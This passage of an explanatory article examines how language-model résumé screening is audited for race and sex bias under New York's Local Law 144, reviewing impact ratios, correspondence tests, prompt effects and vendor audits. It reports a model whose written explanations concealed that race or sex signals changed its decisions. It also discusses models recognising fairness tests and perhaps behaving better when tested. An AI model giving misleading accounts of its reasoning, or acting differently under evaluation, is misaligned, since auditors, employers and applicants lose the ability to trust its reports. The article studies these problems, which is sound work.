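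They also checked real data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and used a fixed cut-off of 50 out of 100. Each model was tested for sex and for ethnicity, and the median and the actual cut-off led to different conclusions in four of the 20 tests. In three of the four, a group's ratio was below 0.80 at the actual cut-off but not at the median. One of these was close to a rounding difference (0.800 at the median against 0.786), but the other two differences were larger. For example, one model's ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the actual cut-off. In the fourth test, a group's ratio was below 0.80 only at the median.

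The median ratio was right most of the time in this company's data, and it improved on the city's first draft, which compared average scores. In those four cases, the ratio of averages never fell below 0.84. The obvious fix is to use the employer's own cut-off whenever there is one, as Filippi and colleagues also recommend. When nobody knows which cut-off will apply, they suggest averaging the ratio over many possible ones.

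### How many people a ratio needs

A ratio can also be low by chance. Suppose a tool truly passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, a ratio of exactly 0.80. An auditor wants to detect that gap four times out of five (80% power), while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when the groups are really equal. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

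Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. With a slightly more exact formula, the auditor needs roughly 390 people per group. That number rises quickly when a job is more selective. If the tool passes 10% of one group and 8% of the other, the ratio is again 0.80, but the auditor needs about 3,200 people per group.

Most employers don't have that many applicants from every group for one job, and small samples can easily produce low ratios by chance. If a tool treats two groups of 50 people identically and passes half of each on average, the lower group's ratio will still fall below 0.80 about a quarter of the time. In the City of New York's example, the ratio of 0.789 for Native American and Alaska Native women would have been 0.90 if one more of the 17 had moved forward.

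A small group can also distort other groups' results, because the group with the highest rate becomes the standard for all the others. In the city's "culture fit" example, the top rate of 75% belongs to 16 Hispanic men and to four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men. Small groups reach extreme rates by chance more often than large ones, and when one of them sets the standard, larger groups can look disadvantaged because of chance alone. The rule does not require a margin of error or a significance test beside each ratio, so readers of the published table have to use the counts to judge whether a ratio could be due to chance.

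Separating results by job can reveal gaps that pooling can hide, but it leaves many groups too small to test. Even in the pymetrics data, which averaged 2,404 applications per position, Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. If the auditor also separates a language model's records by prompt, the groups are likely to be even smaller.

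To deal with small numbers, the city exempts groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratio calculation. The auditor must still publish such a group's rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. But the 2% limit is based on a group's share of the data, while statistical reliability depends mainly on the number of people in the group. In an audit of 500 people, a group of 15 is 3% of the data, so the auditor must calculate a ratio that means almost nothing. In a vendor's audit of 100,000 people, a group of 1,900 falls under the limit, although it is nearly five times as large as the 390 in the calculation above. The exemption therefore applies to larger groups in large pooled audits, where auditors need it least.

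Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object to the exclusion on other grounds. By their figures from the 2020 census, Native American and Alaska Native women make up about 0.1% of New York's population, as do Native American and Alaska Native men. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up even less. Women of two or more races, about 129,000 people, are only 1.8%. If applicants resembled the city's population, auditors could leave all of these groups out of the combined ratios for sex and race every year. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the rule. That would put the groups back in the tables, but one or two decisions could greatly change their ratios. It seems better to require a minimum count and a margin of error, and to let auditors combine several years of data. The same problem would arise with ratios for people with a particular disability, whom the city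 does not require auditors to count.

### Who applied, and whether the choice was right

Because a selection rate is divided by the number of people who applied, the impact ratio can change when the tool has not. Suppose a model passes every applicant with a nursing licence and rejects the rest. A hundred women and a hundred men apply, 80 of each have the licence, and the ratio is 1.00. The next month the employer also advertises on a general job site, which brings in another hundred men, of whom 20 are licensed. Now only 100 of 200 men pass, and their ratio drops to 0.63. An advertisement can also make the ratio look good by putting off all but the best-qualified women, because those who do apply will pass at a high rate.

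The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. An employer that picked candidates by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample. This gap matters more for a prompted language model than for a traditional selection test. An employer that buys a test can ask for a study of how well it predicts performance, while a recruiter who just wrote a prompt has probably not checked whether the model's output distinguishes better candidates from worse ones.

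Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They took 186 real job descriptions and used language models to write a résumé that met the requirements of each. They then made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and worse ones by removing one to three required ones, so they knew which candidate in a pair was stronger. They gave the pairs to nine models, which could choose a candidate or decline.

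When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% to 59% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% to 50%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models chose the stronger candidate at least 95% of the time. Most errors were failures to choose either candidate. The models chose the weaker candidate much less often, except for the smallest Llama model. On anonymized real résumés, accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on average.

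Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, and larger models generally did better in the study, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes. But employers don't always pay for the best model. Two employers could publish identical impact ratios even if one's model reliably identified the stronger candidate and the other's often could not. Castleman and colleagues conclude that auditors should measure validity and fairness separately, since a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

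### Audit-style ratios for general-purpose models

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) use ratios much like the city's to compare nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a tool built for hiring by the recruiting software vendor Eightfold. All four authors work for Eightfold, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

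The researchers used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold's software first removed names, addresses and other personal details. Each language model then received the résumé, the job description and a prompt with six criteria and an instruction not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected attributes. The researchers counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median.

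The accuracy column below gives the chance that a model scored a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Candidates counted as successful if they at least reached a stage such as an on-site interview. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio of any group.

| Model | Accuracy | By sex | By race | By sex and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
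| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4-Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Every language model's impact ratio fell below 0.80 for at least one combination of sex and race, and all but DeepSeek R1's did so for race alone. No model had seen a candidate's name or stated race, so an audit that only swapped names would have detected nothing. The ratio is most useful in cases like this, where an employer considering one of these models with a similar prompt would have good reason to look further before using it.

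The figures are less conclusive than the table suggests, though, for reasons that also apply to the city's audits. Some of the low ratios are within the margin of error of 0.80. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 for race, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.85. That ratio compares Native American and Alaska Native candidates with Asian candidates, who had the highest rate. The ratio was 0.86 for Black candidates and 0.90 for white candidates. Llama 3.1-405B's low ratio is too far below 0.80 for its margin of error to explain.

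Ties matter here too. About 68% of candidates reached GPT-4o's median, so at least 18% scored exactly the median. The city's rule counts only people above the median, so an official audit of the same scores would have changed all of those tied candidates from selected to not selected, and might have produced quite different ratios. The sample also covers many industries and roles, and the authors report no ratios by job, so Match Score's 0.96 is a pooled figure of the kind that looked reassuring for pymetrics.

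The accuracy comparison also calls for some caution. The candidates came from Eightfold's own audit data, so recruiters may have seen a Match Score before deciding whom to interview. If they did, the product influenced the outcomes that the study used to measure its accuracy. The language models also had only one prompt each and no training on hiring data, while Eightfold had trained Match Score for this task. If the accuracy figures are right, they weaken the argument that the language models' racial gaps are necessary for good selection, because the more accurate tool had smaller gaps.

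The ratios do not show why the gaps arose. The language models may have penalized something that correlates with race but has no bearing on the job, or the groups in this sample may have differed in relevant experience. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, several favored Black candidates and women, and the models generally chose white men least often. A model with that preference could still pass Black applicants at a lower rate in a real pool if their résumés differed in ways that mattered to its decisions. An employer with only the ratio could not tell whether to rewrite the prompt or advertise the job elsewhere.

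## How much does a language model's measured bias change with the model, the prompt and the test?

Unlike an impact ratio, a correspondence test can show whether a model itself treats groups differently, because the applications it compares differ only in signals of race or sex. Such tests of language models have often produced conflicting results, even about which group a given model favors.

### How a correspondence test on a model works

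In a traditional correspondence test, researchers send invented applications to real employers, who would notice eight copies of the same résumé. A language model can assess each copy in a separate request, so researchers can compare how it treats the same application under many names.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). They changed the name, title and pronouns, removed remarks such as a mention of a husband, and replaced the college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They took the names from North Carolina's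 voter file, keeping those that most strongly indicated one group.

They then asked eight models to summarize each candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Because all eight versions had the same qualifications, a consistent difference in average scores had to come from the names and other details the researchers had changed. In separate requests, they asked the models to state the candidate's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without that check, equal scores might only mean that a model had not connected the names with any group.

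In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo make yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The model advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated both candidates alike in the rest, so the advancement rate was higher for white-named candidates by (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

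Gaebler and colleagues also calculated impact ratios from GPT-3.5's scores for the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants with a cut-off of 5, less often with a cut-off of 4, and about equally often with a cut-off of 3. These estimates were imprecise and could not show whether the applicants differed in quality. The correspondence test's results were clearer. When the applications were otherwise the same, the models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white candidates.

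A correspondence test detects only disparate treatment that comes from the signals the researchers changed. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical classifier could still predict the applicants' race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text.

### Conflicting early results

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues found a similar preference in an earlier test at Anthropic, reported in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including loans, visas and job offers. The model was more likely to say yes to women and non-white people, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The racial preference was smaller when a name implied the person's race than when the prompt stated it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual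 Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a yes was bad for the person in two of the scenarios, including one about permanently suspending an account, and that human raters had checked only 29 of the 70.

Other studies found the opposite. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's ratings favored advantaged groups. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), the models preferred résumés with white-associated names in about 85% of comparisons. But the second study tested embedding models, as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* notes, rather than the kind of prompted model a recruiter chats with. Embedding models turn texts into numbers so that software can match a résumé to a job by similarity.

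That difference can explain only one of the conflicts. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier tests of prompted models. Two found a preference for historically marginalized groups, four for advantaged groups, and two found a mixture. Differences between the models cannot explain all of this disagreement either, because several of the tests used GPT-3.5. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

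### Older and newer models

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that bias changes from one model to the next, because they gave 14 models the same task. They paired their invented profiles with 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs. The prompt told each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to give the applicant a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023. The table shows the gaps for six of the models in percentage points.

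| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favor of Black names | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

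None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had no clear racial gap. OpenAI's models favored white names in 2023, slightly favored Black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026.

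Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias that models had learned from ordinary text, then brought them closer to neutrality. That is plausible but untested, and a single model is a weak basis for a claim about all models from 2023. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favored non-white people in the test by Tamkin and colleagues. GPT-3.5 favored men in Gao and colleagues' test but women in Gaebler and colleagues' study of teaching applications. Different versions may explain some of this, since Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024 and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. Model generation clearly matters when the test stays the same, but a model's release year is not enough to predict which group it will favor.

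Whether gaps of this size meet the four-fifths rule depends on how many people pass. If half of the white candidates get a phone screen, a gap of 2.1 percentage points gives Black candidates an impact ratio of 0.96. If only 10% do, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.79, just under four-fifths. In an experiment with human employers that Gao and colleagues use as a benchmark, callback rates for white and Black names differed by only about 3.2 points, but white names received 50% more callbacks because few applicants got one at all.

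### Race and sex together

Results for race alone can also hide opposite effects on men and women. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned education, experience, skills and names at random instead of making matched pairs, so the groups were equally qualified on average. The next table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, relative to white men. The last column assumes that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, or about 35% of applicants.

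| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

If an auditor compared only Black and white candidates, the higher scores of Black women would nearly cancel the lower scores of Black men. An and colleagues (2024) put that overall racial difference at 0.07 points in an earlier version of the paper. All five models favored women, and most scored Black men lower than white men, according to VoxDev's article on the study, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

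This supports New York's requirement to report combinations of sex and race. But an ordinary bias audit would probably not detect a gap this small. At a pass rate of 35%, an auditor would need roughly 18,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Researchers can generate that many résumés, but few employers have that many applicants from each group.

### The wording of the prompt

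Simple paraphrasing of the prompt seems to have little effect on measured bias. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator", for example. Across four such versions, GPT-3.5's preferences varied only slightly more than chance would explain. Adding an instruction to follow federal guidance on discrimination also did not change the general pattern.

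Larger changes to the task can affect measured bias more. An, Acquaye and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, 2024) asked models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. Men with white-associated names had the highest acceptance rate overall and men with Hispanic names the lowest, but how the groups compared changed with the prompt template.

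Prompts written to reduce bias have worked better in some studies than in others. Tamkin and colleagues removed most of the differences in Claude 2.0's decisions by methods such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) told seven older models to uphold "company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion". Neither this instruction nor asking the models to explain their answers consistently reduced gender differences. Asking for an explanation also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so an employer who adds that request to a prompt may change its selection rates considerably.

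The wording of a job posting can also change measured bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates. Women received lower ratings when the postings used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Non-white candidates received much lower ratings when a posting used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" than when it used inclusive language. The prompts stated each candidate's race or sex, and a follow-up experiment found that this label was the main cause. The effect might therefore be much weaker for ordinary résumés, which give a name but don't state race or sex.

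### What the recruiter asks the model to return

The same model can favor a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. Gerszberg and colleagues asked their models three questions about the same résumés. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired, and the models usually rated them as more qualified. But most of the models recommended lower pay for women, though the gap was under three cents on the dollar with all industries combined. An audit that covered only hiring decisions would find a preference for women and miss the lower salary offers.

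Measured bias can also depend on whether the model rates résumés or ranks them. *FAIRE* (2025), another résumé benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave slightly lower scores on average to résumés with signals of any race than to the originals. When the model ranked résumés, it placed those with signals of white identity noticeably higher than the rest.

Lukk studied the effect of format more systematically, but for charitable aid, not hiring. He wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills and education, based on patterns in real GoFundMe campaigns, and varied the names. Fourteen models rated requests individually from 1 to 5, ranked groups of requests, and divided $10,000 among them. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants were 0.067 positions behind white claimants,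 Hispanic claimants were probably slightly behind, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. The direction of the difference clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and all the differences are small.

When models divided money among requests that were identical except for names that signalled different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different situations, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models may have recognized the obvious comparisons as bias tests. He also considers a simpler explanation, that an equal split is the correct answer when only the names differ.

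When a model compares candidates side by side, their order also affects its choice. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed-sex pairs, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku chose the candidate in its preferred position in 84.3% of pairs, and Llama 3 8B in 72.3%. These are small, older models, but a recruiting product that listed men first could produce a large gender gap even if the model ignored gender.

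### Adding a realistic context

Most of these tests give the model much less information than an employer would. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether that matters. When they used short prompts that included instructions against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to "only accept candidates in the top 10%".

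Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the model was given information about Meta. Because Meta's page includes language about diversity, the researchers removed that language and retested three commercial models, but the gap stayed about the same.

The effect of context also depended on the answer format. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they received Meta's description and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering, but came back when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone. An employer could hardly have predicted these changes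 from a test of the short prompt.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the signal of race or sex, but its written explanations gave only ordinary reasons and never mentioned race or sex.

The tests covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, and generally did not include a detailed job description. The direction of bias may also differ elsewhere. In the study by An and colleagues, the penalty for Black men was greater for applicants from Florida, Georgia and Texas than for those from California and New York, though five states are too few to explain the difference.

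### Removing the bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to reduce the bias by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. To find a direction in the activations that corresponds to race, they gave a model many texts about Black people and many about white people, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

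When the model then read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to a length of one) and b is the midpoint, the new activation is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose texts about Black people average 2 along the race direction and texts about white people average 6. The researchers would set every résumé's activation to the midpoint, 4, along that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They did this at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

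The method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using different texts. Deleting names would not have removed that signal. Most models lost little general ability. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 percentage points and Gemma 2 27B's by 0.5, though Gemma 3 12B's fell by 3.7.

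This is better evidence of a working remedy than the mixed results from instructions, but many employers could not apply the method themselves. It requires access to the model's activations, and the researchers applied it only to models that anyone can download. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would need the developer to apply it. The method also removes only the attributes for which someone has found a direction in those activations.

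### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested in September whether Lukk's reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented profiles for each area and combined every profile with 40 names, five for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 each rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

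The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of three areas and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. One or two of these comparisons would normally look significant by chance, so they applied a statistical correction, and none remained significant after it.

In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than white names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the difference in Lukk's study. The gap in lending was almost the same, at 0.045 points, and its interval was further from zero. The models may therefore have slightly favored Black names in ratings, but this hardly affected decisions. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names averaged 56% and were within half a percentage point of each other, so the impact ratio was very close to 1.00.

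The first ranking results for hiring were too imprecise to rule out the reversal, so the researchers expanded the dataset to five times its original size. The added data narrowed the estimated difference between Black and white names to 0.008 positions and ruled out a penalty as large as the 0.067 positions Lukk had found for Asian claimants. The researchers decided to add data after seeing the first result, which makes this evidence somewhat weaker than a test planned in advance. They did not add ranking data for lending or triage. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found.

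To check that their analysis could find bias, the researchers added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, and the disputed differences are about that size. This check tested only the statistics, so it cannot show whether a model would act differently outside a test. The researchers also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. The estimates pointed in the same directions as his but were too imprecise to confirm his results.

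The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. Being first on a list raised an application by 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex in the rankings. The data are not enough to establish that order really has the larger effect. Results were similar when the models gave their decisions through function calls, the structured commands that agents use to operate other software, so the format of the answer made no clear difference.

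One apparent effect of wording came from a mistake in the test's design. With a reworded prompt, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than white names. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original prompt, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. A correspondence test is supposed to prevent such mismatches, and an outsider who saw only the final result could not have noticed this one.

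### Did the models recognize the test?

In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request that it had already answered and asked what the request was for. They first gave the model a list of options that included a test of fairness, and later asked the same thing as an open question. The table gives the results for rankings.

| What differed between the four applications | All four tied | Called a fairness test, with options | Called a fairness test, open question |
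|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name, with one for each racial or ethnic group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a minor detail, such as a hobby | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Qualifications and racial or ethnic group | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Qualifications, with all names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models almost always recognized the obvious fairness tests, but they also reported a fairness test when only a hobby differed. When they chose from a list of options, they also called most sets with no racial difference fairness tests, evidently because the list suggested that answer. When asked an open-ended question, they rarely identified the tests that the researchers had disguised by varying the qualifications.

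The ties are not good evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. The instructions allowed ties, and equal ranks are a sensible answer for equal applications. For the same reason, though, such a test reveals almost nothing about how a model treats candidates whose qualifications differ. Employers rarely receive four identical résumés. (If models behave differently when they recognize a test, that also matters for enforcement.)

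### Little bias, or tests that cannot detect it?

The recent studies could mean that current models have very little bias based on names. The disguised rankings support this interpretation, because the models showed no clear racial difference and rarely identified the rankings as tests when asked openly. GPT-5.4 mini had no clear gap in about 24,000 pairs, and even in Lukk's study all 14 models had low overall scores for demographic bias. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that newer models had become less biased by explicit race and gender.

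The other reading is that models behave well in tests and worse in real use. Lukk's comparison of $36 with $121 is probably the best evidence for this, but some of the increase could be noise. He averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favored. Random variation alone makes such an average larger than zero, and there is much more variation when the requests differ than when the models split the money equally. He also points out that models seldom split the money equally when identical people gave different reasons for needing help, which might suggest that they are especially careful about race. But a person's reason for needing help is relevant to the decision and their name is not, so the difference could reflect ordinary good judgment rather than caution about race.

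The first reading seems more likely for the narrow case the September study tested: short prompts, invented profiles and names as the only signal of race and sex. It has less support beyond that. The researchers did not check whether the models connected the names with the intended groups, as Gaebler and colleagues had done, so the effect may be missing partly because the models did not make that connection. They also turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could. When they turned it on for two models, the preference for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, which suggests that reasoning does not bring the bias back, at least with a short prompt.

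The larger uncertainty is whether Vohra and Ravikiran's result holds for more detailed prompts. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with short prompts, but a gap appeared when they added details that a real employer might include. They tested older models, and newer ones may handle such details better, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not test this.

Bias may also come from signals other than names. Lukk cites experiments in which models expressed positive views of Black people when asked directly but made very negative associations with text in African American dialect. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* found that bias related to educational background remained significant in newer models. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 cases, found through a deliberate search, in which GPT-5.4 made stereotyped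 choices while playing characters from different groups. These cases show that the model can still produce stereotypes, but they don't show that it applies them to job applicants.

### What one test result can support

A well-matched correspondence test that finds a clear gap is good evidence that the tested configuration treats the names differently, but it does not show that the model would favor the same group with another prompt. A test that finds no gap supports a weaker conclusion, because it can rule out only differences large enough for it to detect.

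An employer that uses one of the five models from the September study to rate job applications, with the same short prompt, could reasonably cite the study as evidence against a large effect of names on the ratings. It would need a new test if it added a page about its culture to the prompt and told the model to accept only the top 10%, because those changes brought the gaps back in Karvonen and Marks's tests. It would also need a new test if it asked the model to rank candidates side by side, because the order of the list could then affect who gets an interview.

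Even a good result for the exact configuration would not predict the employer's impact ratios. In Eightfold's comparison, the language models had low ratios even though they never received a name. An employer needs separate tests to find out whether its model reacts to names and whether its applicants pass at different rates.

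## What can a vendor's audit certify for an employer that writes its own prompts?

Under Local Law 144, an employer that buys a screening product can rely on an audit that the vendor arranged for many customers at once, instead of testing its own configuration. How well that audit describes the employer's screening depends on which company controls each part of the configuration and when the parts change.

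### Who controls what

Three companies usually share control of a product built on a language model.

| Company | What it controls | A change that could alter who passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), later training, and when old versions are withdrawn | Replacing one version with its successor |
| Vendor | The choice of model, the product's standing prompt, the conversion of résumés into text, and the output scale | Leaving volunteer work out of the converted résumé |
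| Employer | The job criteria, the cut-off and the human review | Adding "a stable work history" to the criteria |

The model receives the vendor's prompt and the employer's criteria together, so responsibility for a result can be hard to divide. Suppose the vendor's prompt tells the model to ignore career gaps, and an employer then asks for a stable work history. A parent who took two years off could pass or fail depending on how the model combines the two instructions, and that may change with a new version of the model. The developer, the vendor and the employer could each have tested their own part without anyone testing that combination.

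An employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot takes on most of the vendor's role, because it writes the whole prompt. New York makes the employer or employment agency responsible for the audit whether or not it writes the prompt, while the European Union and Colorado have also put duties on developers.

### Which records the auditor may use

The City of New York sets out an order of preference for the data:

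1. The auditor normally uses historical data from the tool's past use.
2. An employer may rely on other employers' records only if it gave the auditor its own, or if it has never used the tool.
3. If the auditor decides that there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, test data may take their place. The published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

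The city gives three examples of how the rules apply. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on other employers' records or on test data. An employment agency with only six months of records, too few for its own audit, may use test data or join a shared audit if it contributes its records. An employer with three years of ample records may use those alone or join a shared audit, but may not rely on test data.

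The third case causes trouble when an employer can rewrite the prompt. Suppose it does so a week before its next audit is due, and all its records come from older prompts. It could run the new prompt on past applications, but it didn't use that prompt to assess those candidates, so the results would seem to count as test data. The auditor could add these results to the report, since the rule sets only a minimum, but the required figures would have to describe the old prompts.

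One could instead argue that the new prompt creates a new tool, which has no history of use. An audit could then use test data, but the employer would need a new audit before every substantial rewrite. Neither the rule nor the city's FAQ explains when a changed tool becomes a different one.

An employer that prompts a chatbot directly has no vendor to gather records from other employers that used the same prompt, so before its first use it would probably have to rely on test data. In practice, test data is a weak basis for an audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure the tool, and in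 others every group had the same selection rate.

### How one audit came to serve many customers

Vendors are often better placed than employers to collect the records. The city's second draft rule, from December 2022, clarified that several employers using the same tool could share an audit if they supplied historical data. The final rule added the three cases above, and the FAQ confirmed that a vendor may commission an audit and coordinate data collection.

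The rule sets no minimum on how much data each employer must contribute to a shared audit. Suppose a vendor pools records of 25,000 men, 50% of whom pass, and 25,000 women, 48% of whom pass. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.96. One employer contributed records of 100 men and 100 women, and it passed 50 of the men but only 20 of the women, a ratio of 0.40. Without that employer's records, the pooled ratio would still be 0.96 after rounding. The employer has met the condition for relying on the shared audit and may post the 0.96 on its website.

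Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appear in more than one place without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, and these audits seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rule allows employers to share results, and the researchers couldn't always establish why results were duplicated. But a job applicant who read the JetBlue audit could not have known whether the figures described JetBlue's hiring.

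### A year under one audit

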